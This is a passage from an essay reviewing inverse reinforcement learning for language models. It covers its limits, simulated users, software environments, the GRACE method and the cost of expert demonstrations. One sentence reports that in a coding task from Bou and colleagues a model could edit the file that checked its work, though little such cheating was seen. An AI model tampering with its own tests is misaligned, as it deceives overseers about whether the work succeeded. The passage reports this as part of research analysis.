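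None of this has experimental support yet. The paper appeared in a conference track for "Blue Sky Ideas", and its only illustration is a toy world in which a faulty high score gets corrected. As a working example, it cites an earlier method from *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025). That method trains networks to compress and reconstruct expert data, and gives an agent a bonus for reaching states that resemble the data. The bonus helps the agent explore, but this does not show that it captures what the expert values.

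What a person's recordings contain can be quite different from what the person prefers. A commuter who sits in traffic every day produces recordings full of traffic jams, so a similarity score would rate jams highly. Ordinary IRL compares her record with what she would have encountered under other policies, so it can infer that every road was jammed. The proposal also does little about coverage, because without bad examples, an excellent answer to a new kind of question looks as unfamiliar as a terrible one.

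The length experiment is the closest thing to a test, although its reward was learned by comparison with a policy's answers. The researchers could find the faulty feature and remove it, which supports the argument for rewards that people can read and edit. The experiment also shows how badly a fixed reward can fail before anyone corrects it.

### Conversations, websites and code

The transition law is certain only while the model is writing, because when a user replies or a web page loads, the next text comes from outside the model. A doctor may ask "How long have you had the pain?" because the answer will help her. A learner that scores each message separately may treat the question as valuable in itself and keep asking it even if nobody answers. To learn better, it needs a model of how patients respond, including to clumsy questions that the doctor would never ask.

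Real people reply too slowly to be used in the inner loop. After a warm-up, Ye and colleagues went through their 200,000 prompts twice more. If a person had replied to one answer per prompt on each pass, at one minute per reply, the replies would have taken about 6,700 hours. Simulated users are faster, but they are again an inexact copy of the real environment.

Software has similar problems. An online shop changes its layout or runs out of stock, and the text on the screen may not show everything that matters. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The model may also be able to change the test. In the coding task from Bou and colleagues, the model could edit the file that checked its work, though they saw little such cheating.

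*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) applied IRL to agents that act in software. A language model writes candidate reward functions as program code, and an evolutionary search improves them until they fit the expert's recorded actions. People can read and check the resulting code. The tests included AndroidWorld, in which an agent operates phone apps, and the learned rewards led to strong policies. Training those policies still required a working copy of the apps.

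### The price of experts and built environments

Most of these experiments did not involve paying experts. GPT-5.1 or GPT-5-Chat wrote the answers for two of them, and the research abstracts already existed. Fanconi and colleagues used arithmetic solutions collected from people, but language models wrote their medical examples and doctors only checked the quality. Learning from another model is cheap, but it passes on that model's mistakes and provides little evidence of how well IRL works with demonstrations from human experts.

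Suppose a specialist earns $200 an hour, the illustrative rate used earlier for robot demonstrations, and takes half an hour to write a good answer. Each answer would then cost $100, compared with about $13 for a short robot demonstration at the same rate. The 4,000 answers used by Wiliński and colleagues would cost $400,000, and the 200,000 used by Ye and colleagues would cost $20 million.

Learned rewards may be most useful when the budget is small. With 500 answers, which would cost $50,000 on these assumptions, the fine-tuned model won 57.9% of comparisons with the original model. The win rate with a learned reward was 64.6% without fine-tuning and 65.5% after it.

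AI companies hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade answers, and they pay for environments such as working copies of websites with tasks to complete. Most of this work goes into training methods other than IRL: supervised fine-tuning, rewards learned from comparisons, and reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. The prices companies pay therefore indicate what the inputs to IRL would cost, but they aren't evidence that IRL works. An environment with a reliable checker already has a reward, so IRL has the most to add where nobody can write such a checker.
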